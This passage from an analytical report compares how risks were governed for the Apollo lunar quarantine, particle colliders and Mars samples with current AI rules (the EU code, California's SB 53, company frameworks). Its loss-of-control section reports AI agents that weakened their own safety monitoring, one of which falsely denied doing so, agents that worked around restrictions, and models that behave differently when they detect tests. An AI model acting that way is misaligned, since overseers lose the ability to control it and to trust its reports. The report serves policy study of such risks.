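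The official probabilities had no better basis than Arthur Compton's figure for the atomic bomb. In March 1966 George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, told Congress that the chance of bringing back anything deadly was one in a hundred million. At a hearing a few months later he put it at one in a billion. Carter mentions no new evidence that could explain the change.

The laboratory was not ready in time. An inspection in late 1968 found 140 deficiencies, and in a rehearsal the following March every laboratory in the building had at least one break in containment. The committee's chairman, David Sencer, told NASA that the agencies could not certify the building without drastic changes, and listed 22 things to do. The leader of the inspection suggested testing the building with Q fever, which makes people ill for several days. NASA objected strongly, and the committee advised against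 it because a leak might have made much of Houston ill.

Nobody tested the building with a live germ, and nobody checked that NASA had made all the changes it promised. Managers certified their own areas as ready, the last of them less than 24 hours before the astronauts landed. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) adds that technicians thought a final rehearsal in June had gone as badly as the one in March, but the laboratory's temporary director declared it a success.

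The largest gap in containment came during recovery in the Pacific Ocean. NASA had planned to lift the sealed capsule onto an aircraft carrier and open it inside a containment unit. In October 1966 it discovered that no American carrier had a deck crane rated to lift the capsule in high seas with the crew inside, so the astronauts would have to climb out while the capsule was still in the water.

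The committee accepted this plan because the capsule's filters were supposed to clean the air on the way home. That left only the astronauts as possible carriers, and they could wear isolation suits. But this reasoning left out loose dust inside the capsule, a modelling error of the kind that Ord and colleagues describe. By the time the committee raised the problem in 1968, NASA had already committed to the plan. The capsule would also vent air into the atmosphere at 10,000 feet, and NASA rejected a filter for the vent because it would weigh 30 pounds.

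Wolf Vishniac, who represented the academy on the committee, said that opening the capsule at sea made the rest of the quarantine pointless. Sencer sent NASA a strong protest but accepted the plan. According to Carter, Sencer did not want to be remembered as the man who stopped America from reaching the Moon in time.

On 24 July 1969, Navy swimmers opened the hatch, passed in the suits and sprayed disinfectant around the opening. The committee was satisfied that nothing had escaped, but the astronauts later found seawater inside their suits, which suggests the suits leaked.

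More leaks followed in Houston. By Carter's count, two breaks in containment put six laboratory workers into quarantine. After Apollo 12, a cut glove exposed 11 people, and the National Research Council reports that others fled before the guards could detain them. Staff left many breaches unreported, partly because they were sure the Moon was sterile. They also knew about the open capsule, so they saw little point in strict rules in Houston.

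NASA planned to break quarantine if an astronaut had a medical emergency that the laboratory could not treat. This was a serious flaw in the rules themselves, because an astronaut dying of a lunar disease would have been the most dangerous person to let out.

NASA was more careful about ending the quarantine. Its official history, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, recounts that by early 1970 the committee wanted to stop isolating crews. The academy's Space Science Board wanted to keep the rule for Apollo 13, which was going to a different kind of terrain but never landed on the Moon. NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14 because the crew would bring back a deep core sample, then ended it in April 1971, after tests on samples from three missions had found no life. Keeping it for Apollo 14 was sensible even though earlier samples had shown no life, since samples from the surface might reveal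 little about deeper material.

However, the laboratory found living bacteria from Earth in a camera that Apollo 12 had retrieved from an old lander. Scientists concluded at the time that the bacteria had survived on the Moon, but the laboratory's staff may have contaminated the camera, which would mean the laboratory failed to keep its own tests clean.

### A good outcome and a poor procedure

In 2002, the National Research Council judged the quarantine a failure. It wrote that if the lunar material had contained lethal microbes, they would have infected the Earth in both the Pacific and Houston. Carter thought it debatable whether the laboratory could have contained anything dangerous.

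In 2023 Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, reassessed the Apollo quarantine in the journal *Isis*. Scoles's *Cosmic luck* reports that he found the precautions more inadequate than had been widely known. A news article, *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not*, reports that 24 exposed workers went into quarantine, four times Carter's figure. It quotes Degroot as concluding that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". According to IFLScience's *After returning from the moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*, John Rummel, who later drafted NASA's size limit for Mars samples, said "we would have been toast" if the capsule had carried organisms able to reproduce in the ocean.

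Degroot is right that the absence of a lunar epidemic is evidence only about the Moon. A lifeless Moon could not have caused an epidemic however poor the quarantine was, so the outcome doesn't show whether the quarantine worked.

Christopher Kraft, a NASA flight controller, called NASA's lunar quarantine programme "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". He had a point about the Moon, which most scientists had expected to be lifeless. But if NASA thought the danger was too small to bother with, it could have said so and argued against a quarantine. Instead, it assured the public that it was taking every precaution.

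The National Research Council thought a strict quarantine should be easier for Mars because robots will bring back the samples, so there will be no crew whose safety has to come first. It also wanted a management structure that would stop anyone from overruling the precautions for convenience. Containment would still depend on people, though. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a King's College London study that counted 71 accidental or deliberate releases of infectious pathogens between 1975 and 2016. It also reports that by 2011 NASA had lost 517 of the extraterrestrial samples it had lent out, including some that were stolen. Only a little over half of the lost samples were ever found.

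### What people believed

There is little direct evidence about public trust in these reviews. The Science Media Centre's *Kiwis surveyed on the Large Hadron Collider* describes a poll of 750 adults in New Zealand, taken around the time the LHC started up. It reports that 10% were concerned that the machine would create a black hole, and that 27% were moderately to very concerned that a black hole would end the world. The second figure seems to cover only the 53% who had followed the news fairly closely, which would make it about 14% of all respondents. The two figures do not fit together well, but they suggest that roughly one adult in ten was worried after CERN had published three reassuring reports. The poll did not establish whether those people had heard of the reports.

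Some of the worry may have come from fiction. *ALICE and the Apocalypse*, an essay on colliders in popular culture, argues that popular media and conspiracy websites fed these fears, and that physicists struggled to explain what separated science from science fiction. The same thing had happened with Apollo. Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly germ from space was a bestseller in the summer of 1969, and thousands of people wrote to NASA about moon germs. NASA reassured them, but they heard little about the quarantine's leaks, so any trust it won that way would not be evidence of how good the quarantine was.

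*Public Support and Ideological Resistance to Large-Scale Research Infrastructures* (2026), by Francesco Giffoni and colleagues, some of whom work at CERN, reports a much larger survey about CERN's next collider. Of the 10,448 people questioned in nine countries, 66% were willing to help pay for it. Many of those who refused were short of money or preferred to spend it on something else, but one group objected because they distrusted scientific institutions. People in this group often had a good education, an above-average income and a strong interest in science, so giving them more facts would probably not change their minds. However, the survey asked about money, and someone can refuse to pay for a collider without thinking it dangerous.

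Experiments on everyday statistics suggest that CERN's officials worried too much about admitting any doubt. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments in which people read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the facts were. The experiments had 5,780 participants in total, and one ran on the BBC News website, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, by Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, describes a growing body of research with similar findings.

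These results only partly apply to colliders. An uncertain immigration figure does not threaten the reader's life, and the experiments did not compare an admission of doubt with a claim of zero risk. CERN would also have had to express its doubts in words, the format that reduced trust more, though the loss was still small. Van der Bles also warned that reporting uncertain numbers as absolutes can backfire "if people end up feeling misled". A claim of zero risk seems especially likely to backfire this way, because a single published objection can make it look dishonest.

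Brookhaven National Laboratory handled one later scare better. The physicist Horatiu Nastase had written that RHIC's collisions could produce the analogue of a black hole. The laboratory's *Black Holes at RHIC?* explains that the resemblance was mathematical, and that the fireball from a collision could not grow by swallowing matter. The laboratory was as confident as CERN's officials, but it gave readers a reason they could check with another physicist.

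The table applies the four questions to each case. "Evidence missing" means that there is no direct measurement of public trust to go on.

| Case | Did the feared event happen? | Did the argument survive scrutiny? | Did people follow the procedure? | Did the public trust the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC | No sign of it in 25 runs | The verdict did; the first version of the argument did not | Few rules existed; approval came before the panel's report | Evidence missing |
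| LHC | No sign of it since 2009, but slow growth could go unnoticed | Stronger arguments replaced the early ones | Few rules existed; the reviews were finished before start-up | Partial: one small poll on fear and a survey on funding |
| Apollo quarantine | No | A lifeless Moon, yes; a clean capsule, no | No, with many breaches | Evidence missing, apart from worried letters |
| Mars samples | No samples have arrived | Reviewers upheld the limits in 2025 | Not yet tested on real samples | Evidence missing, apart from about 75 comments to NASA |
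| METI | Too early to know; one reply could come in 2042 | No agreed argument exists | Voluntary rules; most senders did not consult | Evidence missing |

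## How AI rules now decide which risks need standards

CERN's reviewers considered only scenarios that scientists had already published. People who write AI standards must also choose which dangers to address, and some of their choices now create legal duties. The European Union, California, AI companies and technical standards bodies choose in different ways, but none waits for proof that a disaster is likely.

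### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) pose "systemic risk". This roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way to meet the duties. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the code's chapter on safety and security.

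The code names four risks outright, and developers who sign it must assess them whether or not they think them serious:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

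Developers must also search for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. Developers should also consider whether the harm would come quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse.

A risk can reach this stage without any measurement or incident. The developer writes scenarios for how the harm could happen, and where data are too limited for a complete assessment, the code applies the precautionary principle and has developers extrapolate from current trends. This process takes in a wider range of risks than CERN's.

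Measurement matters more when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm, though it can express these estimates in words such as "moderate". For the four named risks, it must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must justify those tiers and add a safety margin, partly in case its tests missed some of what the model can do. The margin is a sensible allowance for argument error, but the code gives no rule for how wide it should be.

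Each developer sets its own acceptance threshold and judges its own model, and the Commission's AI Office checks the work. The Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

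The AI Office may not have enough people to check very much. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, while the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for a safety unit of 100. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

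A risk that a developer found through its own search can be removed from the list at the next assessment, but the four named risks stay until the code changes. The lead drafters recommended reviewing the code regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

However, a developer need not arrange outside evaluations of a risk if its model scores no higher than an older "safe reference model" and raises no materially different scenario. A model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it never went through the code's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. That rule gives considerable weight to a short record without a disaster, which is poor evidence about rare harms.

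### California's numerical definition

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

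- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition fixes the size of the harm but not its probability. (The European limit for Mars samples does the opposite.) Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an incident that kills 51 people:

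0.001 × 51 ≈ 0.05 expected deaths

A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone gives 8,000 expected deaths, as in the Mars example. Whether either case counts depends on the word "material", which the law does not define. The threshold of 50 people looks like a judgement rather than a calculation, since an earlier draft set it at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

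The wording also leaves out manipulation and harm that builds up over many small incidents, both of which the EU code includes. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs an AI model seems to fall outside the definition too, because a person is overseeing the attack.

The legislature chose the list, but large developers set their own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They must publish these thresholds in a safety framework and follow it. This duty applies to companies with revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies meet both criteria.

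Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. This counts even without harm if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

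Only new legislation can change the list of risks, no matter how many incidents developers report. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but the review will not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. Under most of these frameworks, the company adds safeguards or limits access if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one.

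The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an unusually explicit test for which risks to track. A risk must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

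OpenAI decided that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met its criteria. It put other risks, such as models that undermine their own safeguards, in a research category with fewer duties. Requiring risks to be measurable is understandable, because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But a danger can then get less attention because the tests for it are poor.

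In the same version, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks and said it would handle that risk through other policies. A few months later, the EU code listed harmful manipulation as one of its four risks. A company can drop a risk by rewriting its own framework, but California now requires it to publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. This is reasonable for a single release, but small increases compound. If each of ten successive models raised the total risk by 10%, the risk would grow to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰), even though each increase would look small.

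A company may also add safeguards without a clear positive result. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This resembles the presumption behind the Mars rules. The weakness is that the company designs the tests, interprets the results and decides what is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for outsiders to validate these decisions before a release.

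### Technical standards bodies

At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a member proposes a new standard and the national members vote on whether to start work. They need to agree that a standard would be useful, but ISO does not require a set level of evidence about harm. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years and can confirm, revise or withdraw it.

Its main standards on AI risk describe how an organisation should manage risks in general and leave the organisation to identify its own, so they have little effect on whether a particular catastrophe gets attention. This could change in Europe, because the AI Act lets developers rely on the code of practice only until a harmonised European standard replaces it. In California, a developer's framework must explain how it takes national and international standards into account.

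| Rule | Evidence needed to list a risk | Who decides | How a risk comes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, four named risks | Expert judgement | The code's drafters and the Commission | A revision of the code |
| EU code, other risks | A scenario that meets three conditions | The developer, with checks by the AI Office | The developer's next assessment |
| SB 53 | A foreseeable and material risk of a listed kind | The legislature | A new law |
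| OpenAI's framework (2025) | A plausible path to severe harm and a measurable capability | The company | The company rewrites its framework |
| ISO standards | No set level | National members, by vote | Periodic review |

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that rules could have prevented. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations in their review, so they do not say which mistake is worse.

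Some AI risks, such as cyberattacks, now have robust empirical support. Others depend on future capabilities, and the evidence for them comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. A rule that demanded the same kind of evidence for every risk would therefore prioritise the risks that have already begun to cause harm.

The United Nations General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their job is to assess the evidence regularly without prescribing policy. They published their first findings in July 2026, in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

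The panel also describes the evidence dilemma, which it calls "serious but not insurmountable". It says that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. The panel thinks that without independent testing of the kind that medicines and aircraft get, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It recommends no particular law and cannot put a risk on any government's list.

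The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, was less restrained, telling governments at the launch, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). The panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

### Cyberattack as a measured risk

Cyberattacks are the clearest case of a risk that has moved from conjecture to measurement. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that in one competition an AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations.

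The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so.

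The institute had hardened this network and had not deliberately left a way in. But nobody was defending it during the tests, the models' usual safeguards were off, and a set-up mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. The result is therefore a weaker forecast of what would happen to a well-run company. These conditions hardly affect the comparison between April and December, which shows very fast progress.

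OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute thinks its result supports that rating. "Critical" was the highest level in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and it required safeguards during development as well as before release. If "Critical" is still the highest level, OpenAI would have to define a tier above it, because the EU code requires a developer to always have at least one tier that its model has not reached.

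The tests measure what a model can do, but how much harm follows also depends on who gets access, how well the safeguards work and how fast defenders fix their systems. Bengio and colleagues thought it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Still, regulators no longer have to rely on theory to decide whether a model has the capability.

### Loss of control and what incidents can show

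The evidence on loss of control is much harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues use the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. This would require systems that are able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, while others think it implausible.

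In February 2026 the review judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, partly because they failed at long tasks. That judgement quickly became outdated. By July the UN panel was citing a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel also reported growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions.

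Much of the newer evidence comes from AI companies. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. ABC News reported two further cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had acted on real websites in unintended ways, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

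*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, cited that summer's incidents when she called for an international agreement on AI security.

These incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes exceed their instructions outside the laboratory. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because people were able to stop the agents. They also provide little evidence about whether a system could resist a determined effort to shut it down.

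They also don't give a rate. Nineteen cases could mean anything from about two per million agent tasks to two per thousand, depending on whether there were ten million tasks or ten thousand. Outsiders can't tell which is closer without the number of tasks and some idea of how many cases the companies missed. A company that looks harder for misbehaviour will also report more of it, so a long list may reflect good monitoring.

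Testing could in principle measure how often a model misbehaves, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Applied to a model, the 3/n rule for clean Mars samples would set an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour only if the model acted the same way in use as in the test, an assumption researchers don't need to make about rock.

Loss of control is therefore on both the EU's and California's lists, even though there is no measurement of it comparable to the one for cyberattack. Lawmakers and drafters relied on a plausible mechanism, the severity of the harm and expert judgement. The incidents since then make that choice look more reasonable, but they do not establish how likely the worst outcome is. Most of them would probably not count as critical safety incidents in California, since they injured nobody. The agent that weakened its monitoring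 and then denied doing so comes closest to qualifying.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Almost everyone in this debate says that AI policy should follow the evidence. They disagree about what to do when there isn't enough.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that setting the standard of evidence too high leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, and propose 15 goals for such rules.

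Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are more worried about drastic action based on speculation. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could concentrate power and make society more fragile. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient whichever forecast is right.

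Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, take a position between them. They want evidence to guide policy, but they also want policy to help produce evidence faster, for instance by making companies more transparent and protecting outside researchers. Despite the disagreement, Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor all helped write the international review, and Narayanan advised on it.

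Much of the dispute turns on whether the evidence would arrive before the harm. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit and would prevent a harm of 1,000 units, and there is a 1% chance that the danger is real. Acting now costs 1. If there is a 90% chance that a warning would come in time to adopt the rule later, the expected cost of waiting is:

0.01 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000) ≈ 1

Waiting and acting are then about equally good. If the chance of a timely warning is only 50%, the expected loss from waiting is about 5. So someone who expects slow, visible change can reasonably wait, while someone who expects a sudden jump would act, even if they agree on how likely the danger is.

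The calculation assumes that the rule works, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the more drastic proposals would. It also needs a probability for loss of control, which nobody has. But it helps explain why the two sides are closer on reporting duties than on restrictions. A duty to report incidents is a small burden if the danger is imaginary, and it makes a timely warning more likely if the danger is real. SB 53 consists mostly of duties like this. The EU code goes further by barring developers that sign it from proceeding with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The case for that restriction depends much more on how far one trusts the current evidence.

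## Which of these methods carry over to AI risks

The physicists who reviewed the colliders thought the danger was zero or close to it, and argued mainly about how well anyone could prove this. The main difference with AI is that researchers disagree about how large the danger is, and this affects almost every method that AI policy might borrow.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI models on human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In a lecture in Toronto that November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be in control and people could no longer stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. The following week, Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer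 10% than 1% (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). A 10% risk is five million times the upper limit that Dar and colleagues calculated for ten years of RHIC.

Other leading researchers think this is fanciful. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies today's AI, said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term (Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026). At the other extreme, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99% or more, according to Axios (*Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). These views differ partly because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

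Survey figures are lower than Christiano's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's answers from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if rapidly. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of researchers in an international survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. But a researcher can think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about the misuse they see every day.

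Allowing for argument error hardly changes an estimate as high as Christiano's, but it matters a great deal for LeCun's. Suppose a regulator is 99% sure that LeCun is right and the risk is zero, and would put it at 10% if he is wrong:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

One in a thousand is far above any risk limit proposed for the colliders. But the 10% is only an assumption, and LeCun would presumably reject it.

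### Price's "big bang, low bar" argument

Price wrote his essay in response to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. The worst failure of advanced AI could kill all eight billion people.
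3. The risk must therefore be extremely small before anyone can ignore it. As a very crude upper limit, Price suggests the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in ten million.
4. Some of the field's leading scientists think the risk is much higher than that.
5. People who dismiss their warnings have not shown that their own chance of being wrong is small enough.
6. Institutions should therefore take the warnings seriously, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to set them aside.

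He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas for the first premise. Emergency rooms and criminal courts set their standards of proof by how bad each kind of mistake would be. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

Price's example of an institution that failed to do this is NASA before the *Challenger* launch. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's seals, had predicted a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours against flying in the cold. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but after a NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", they overruled their engineers.

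Price admits that the comparison is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about, and NASA had a procedure for hearing them, while the AI scientists were warning about machines that did not exist yet. The five engineers also agreed with each other, whereas major figures in AI disagree. Price replies that the two sides should not get equal weight, because dismissing a real danger would do far more harm than investigating one that turned out not to exist.

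The usual objection is Pascal's mugging, named after a thought experiment in which a mugger talks someone out of their wallet by promising a vast reward at tiny odds. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the harm is big enough, anyone could block anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Price thinks this is a reasonable point, but replies that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities they claim for AI are far from tiny.

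One reply to the charge that AI risk is a Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of an enormous outcome is used to demand action, is that the probabilities claimed for AI are much higher. This reply works only if those probabilities are credible. A mugger could also claim 10% odds, and that would not make the story more believable. The collider reviews suggest a better test: whether someone has described a mechanism that others can examine, as has been done for loss of control of AI.

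Price's conclusion is also ambiguous, because taking a warning seriously could mean anything from reviewing it to banning the technology. His argument is a good case for a full review but a much weaker one for restrictions, because those might be dangerous too. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If there is a serious chance that they are right, Price's low bar for taking a warning seriously applies to warnings about restrictions as well.

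### Earlier models in place of cosmic rays

The natural-experiment argument carries over least well, because advanced AI does not occur in nature. The closest substitute is the record of earlier AI models, which hundreds of millions of people have used without a global catastrophe.

Cosmic rays cause collisions far more energetic than the LHC's, so physicists could argue from a harsher test to a milder one. A new AI model is usually stronger than earlier ones, so inferring its safety from their record means arguing from a milder test to a harsher one. Physicists would face the same difficulty with a 100 TeV collider, where the white-dwarf argument starts to fail.

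LeCun thinks the inference is sound because AI improves gradually. In October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). If he is right, each model is a fair guide to the next, and problems should show up while they are still small.

But gradual improvement in a skill can cause an abrupt change in what a model can do with it. Suppose an attack requires 100 steps in a row, and one failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9%, it succeeds in 90%.

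The inference is weaker still when models recognise that they are being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in Toronto that this already affects how models behave. A system that aimed to escape control would have a reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed. We should therefore expect good behaviour from both safe and dangerous models, so it is weak evidence that a model is safe.

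Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users before everyone else, is still useful for finding ordinary faults. If a fault occurs in one task out of a thousand, there is a 95% chance that it will appear at least once in 3,000 tasks. A stage with few users provides much less evidence about dangers that depend on wide use or on a rare opportunity.

### Safety cases and shared failures

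Safety cases are a closer equivalent of the layered argument for the LHC. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces them to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published sketches of what a safety case might contain.

Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have lost an important focus on design. In most of them, the developer argues that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers test their engines too, but their case for an engine also depends on careful decisions throughout its design. An equivalent case for AI would start before training, cover choices such as how to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, and continue until the developer retired the model. A safety case written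 only at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made. Brookhaven came close to this when it received approval to start RHIC before its panel reported.

As with the collider arguments, extra layers help much less if one cause can make several of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven safety techniques and seven ways they could fail, to assess how much the failures overlap.

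A model that recognises tests could easily make two apparently separate pieces of evidence wrong for the same reason, by hiding a dangerous ability in one test and a dangerous tendency in another.

Giddings and Mangano handled a similar worry by assuming that their first argument, that black holes evaporate, was false. AI developers can do something similar with "control" techniques, which are meant to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. Developers are beginning to apply these techniques to AI agents, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case based on them. Developers also face a harder task than the physicists did because an AI model, unlike a black hole, could look for gaps in the safety argument.

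The individual layers are also much weaker than the collider arguments. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If each approach had an even chance of working and they failed independently, it would take 20 approaches to reduce the chance of all of them failing to one in a million.

### Numerical limits and the Compton constant

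Regulators of other dangerous technologies set numerical limits. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites American limits of 10⁻⁵ fatalities per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ a year for damage to a nuclear reactor's core. These limits would be far too lax for a danger that could kill everyone, since a chance of 10⁻⁴ a year means 800,000 expected deaths a year. Price's one in ten million would mean 800 expected deaths, but he does not say whether it applies to each model, each year or the whole future of AI.

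Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and one of the paper's authors, wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. The paper calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist who reportedly set a limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," Tegmark told The Guardian (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). He hoped that a figure several companies agreed on would create the political will for global safety rules. He calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

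The precedent is less solid than the name suggests, because sources disagree on Compton's limit. The paper gives it as 3 × 10⁻⁵, the newspaper gives it as one in three million, and Pearl Buck had earlier reported three in a million.

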